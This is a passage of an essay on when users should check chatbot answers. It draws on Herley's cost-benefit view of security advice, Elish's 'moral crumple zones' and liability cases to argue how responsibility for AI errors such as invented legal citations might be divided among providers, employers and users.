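For ordinary users, constant checking may be a poor use of time. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made this argument about computer security long before chatbots. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009), he argues that users who ignore security advice are usually not lazy or ignorant. The advice takes more effort than it saves. If a piece of advice lowers the chance of harm H by Δp, it is worth following only if

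Cost of following it < Δp × H

Herley's argument is the Hand formula applied to the people who give advice. One of his examples is phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Phishing affected an estimated 0.37% of users a year. If each victim spent ten hours recovering, the average loss across all users was 2.22 minutes a year. Reading web addresses for one minute a day to spot fake sites would take each user 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the average loss.

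Banks also covered most of the money stolen, which Herley estimated at only $60 million a year in the United States. He valued the victims' time at $96 million. If every user had spent a minute a day following the advice, that time would have been worth $15.9 billion a year. By these estimates, ignoring the advice was reasonable for users and, even counting the banks' losses, for society as a whole.

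Telling people to check every chatbot answer could have the same problem, but the numbers are much less extreme. If 5% of answers are wrong and a two-minute check always reveals the error, checking every answer is worthwhile when an undetected error wastes more than 40 minutes on average. Reading web addresses for a minute a day would be worthwhile only if being phished wasted about 1,640 hours. So Herley's argument may well excuse someone who doesn't check a recipe, but not someone who doesn't check a court filing. Herley also says that his paper should not encourage people to ignore security policies.

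Blame can also fall on users who had little control over what went wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest human may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it had too little. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to judge its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put up with filters that kept clogging. Newspapers still reported that human error was mainly to blame.

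The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is Elish's counterexample. In the 1980s a software error caused massive overdoses while the display showed that the machine had delivered no dose. People blamed the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about it.

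Elish's argument is about how people assign blame, not legal liability. It suggests asking what the person could have seen and done at the time. A café owner whose lease summary omits a clause is somewhat like the Therac-25 technician, because nothing on the screen shows that anything is wrong. But the owner could have read the lease, which weakens the excuse. A lawyer given an invented citation could have looked up the case and removed the citation, so it would be a mistake to call that lawyer a crumple zone.

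### "Fast" in the advertisement, "check everything" in the small print

Elish quotes Elon Musk describing Tesla's steering software in 2015 as "almost to the point where you can take your hands off". Musk also warned that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible.

AI providers can put their users in a similar position. *Lawyers should weigh possible reputational cost of AI use*, in The Lawyer Mag, reports Yuvaraj's observation that providers advertise their tools as making legal advice cheaper and more efficient. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay that credits three AI tools alongside its author, Stein imagines an office worker who asks an AI about a contract clause. A small notice recommends getting a professional's opinion, but the worker only glances at the answer before relying on it in an email.

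Stein calls this behaviour "not irrational", since verifying an answer can easily take longer than generating it. In the club treasurer's case, an advertisement could truthfully promise a newsletter total in seconds instead of 30 minutes. But a treasurer who followed the small print and did a 25-minute check would spend about 26 minutes on average, including the occasional recount, and so save only about four minutes.

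A provider can reply that the warning is true and that only the user knows what is at stake. Those are good reasons to have a warning, but a general warning doesn't tell users which answers to check. Herley found much the same problem with browser warnings about website certificates. As far as he could determine, they were all false alarms, and people learned to click past them.

The provider also usually knows more than the user about where the model fails. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* treats invented material as a foreseeable engineering risk, which makes it harder for a provider to call each case an unforeseeable accident. The paper still describes the lawyers' conduct as an ethical failure, and both they and the provider can be to blame.

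### Who can refuse to use the tool?

Professionals have an option that an operator in the middle of a nuclear accident does not. Williams lists what a lawyer can do when checking is expensive:

- turn down the task
- do it without the AI
- use the AI only for parts that are easy to check
- check everything, even if that means redoing the work
- check what can be checked, accept the remaining risk and sign

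The last option may still leave the lawyer liable. Relying on the tool with no review at all is not on the list.

The strongest reply to the claim that lawyers had no time to check is that they chose a method that needed checking and then didn't check. The client usually can't tell that this has happened, and is paying the lawyer partly to avoid having to find out.

The reply is weaker for people who can't afford a lawyer. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems, so a chatbot may be the only help available. Without it, they would have to rely on their own knowledge of the law, which may be worse than the chatbot's. If so, accepting an answer they can't check could be their best choice under the earlier formulas. But New York's rules on signing court documents apply to them as well as to lawyers, and they have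 no training in how to comply.

Some users find other ways to check. *Credible, Not Always Correct*, a study of people who used AI for legal problems, found that a minority compared answers from several models. Some also posted the AI's advice on Reddit to get opinions before acting on it. Strangers on Reddit may not be reliable judges of legal advice, but a lazy person would be unlikely to ask them.

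### Dividing the responsibility

Several parties can be responsible for the same error. The Second Circuit divided the loss from the sinking equally among the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that had hired the tug. A sensible division of responsibility for AI errors would depend on what each party knows and can change.

Providers have the most control over error rates and the work needed to check an answer. Suppose the treasurer's software cut the check from 25 minutes to 5 by linking each figure to its receipt. By the earlier figures, even a treasurer who cared about nobody else would then check, and the total expected loss for everyone would fall from 150 minutes to about 21. If 10,000 treasurers used the software once a year, the links would save more than 21,000 hours annually. A provider that could add them in a few hundred hours would be what the legal scholar Guido Calabresi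 called the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Providers should also publish error rates for particular tasks, because users need them to judge whether a check is worthwhile. Whether providers should pay for every error is less clear. American banking rules limit a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they report it within two days, even if they wrote their PIN on the card. But unlike a bank, which can see how much money left the account, an AI provider can't see whether someone used an answer in a pub quiz or a grant claim. Users who never had to pay for errors would also have less reason to check.

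Employers decide how much time workers have for checking. A worker who receives 20 AI-drafted reports a day and needs 25 minutes to check each one would need more than eight hours a day just for checking. An employer who assigns that workload and tells workers to verify everything has in effect chosen to accept unchecked reports, and should take most of the blame for the errors. In the barge case, the losses fell on companies, not on the bargee or the men who adjusted the lines. Yuvaraj notes that the consultancy Deloitte similarly gave the Australian government a partial refund for a report with allegedly AI-generated mistakes.

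An employer can also decide that a tool isn't worth the checking. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes how New Jersey's public defender office tried language models for its lawyers' daily work and found that they invented material, missed legal nuances and gave incomplete answers. According to the paper, such failures are unacceptable when a client's case is at stake, and unclear sources make the output hard to verify. The office therefore had good reason to consider tools that find existing documents instead of writing new ones.

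Users know best what they will do with an answer and who will suffer if it is wrong. They should do the quick and easy checks whenever an error would harm other people, and do the work themselves if the only adequate check would take too much time or effort. A user with time for neither can at least tell the next person that nobody has checked the answer, though a lawyer can't transfer the duty to check to a judge this way. The treasurer could give this warning in a few seconds, and the members could then decide whether to trust the total.

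When people who represent themselves file a document, courts could automatically look up every citation and ask for a copy of any case they can't find. This would catch most invented cases before the other side spent hours on them. Gaps in the databases would sometimes make a genuine case look invented, so courts should not fine someone just because a search failed.
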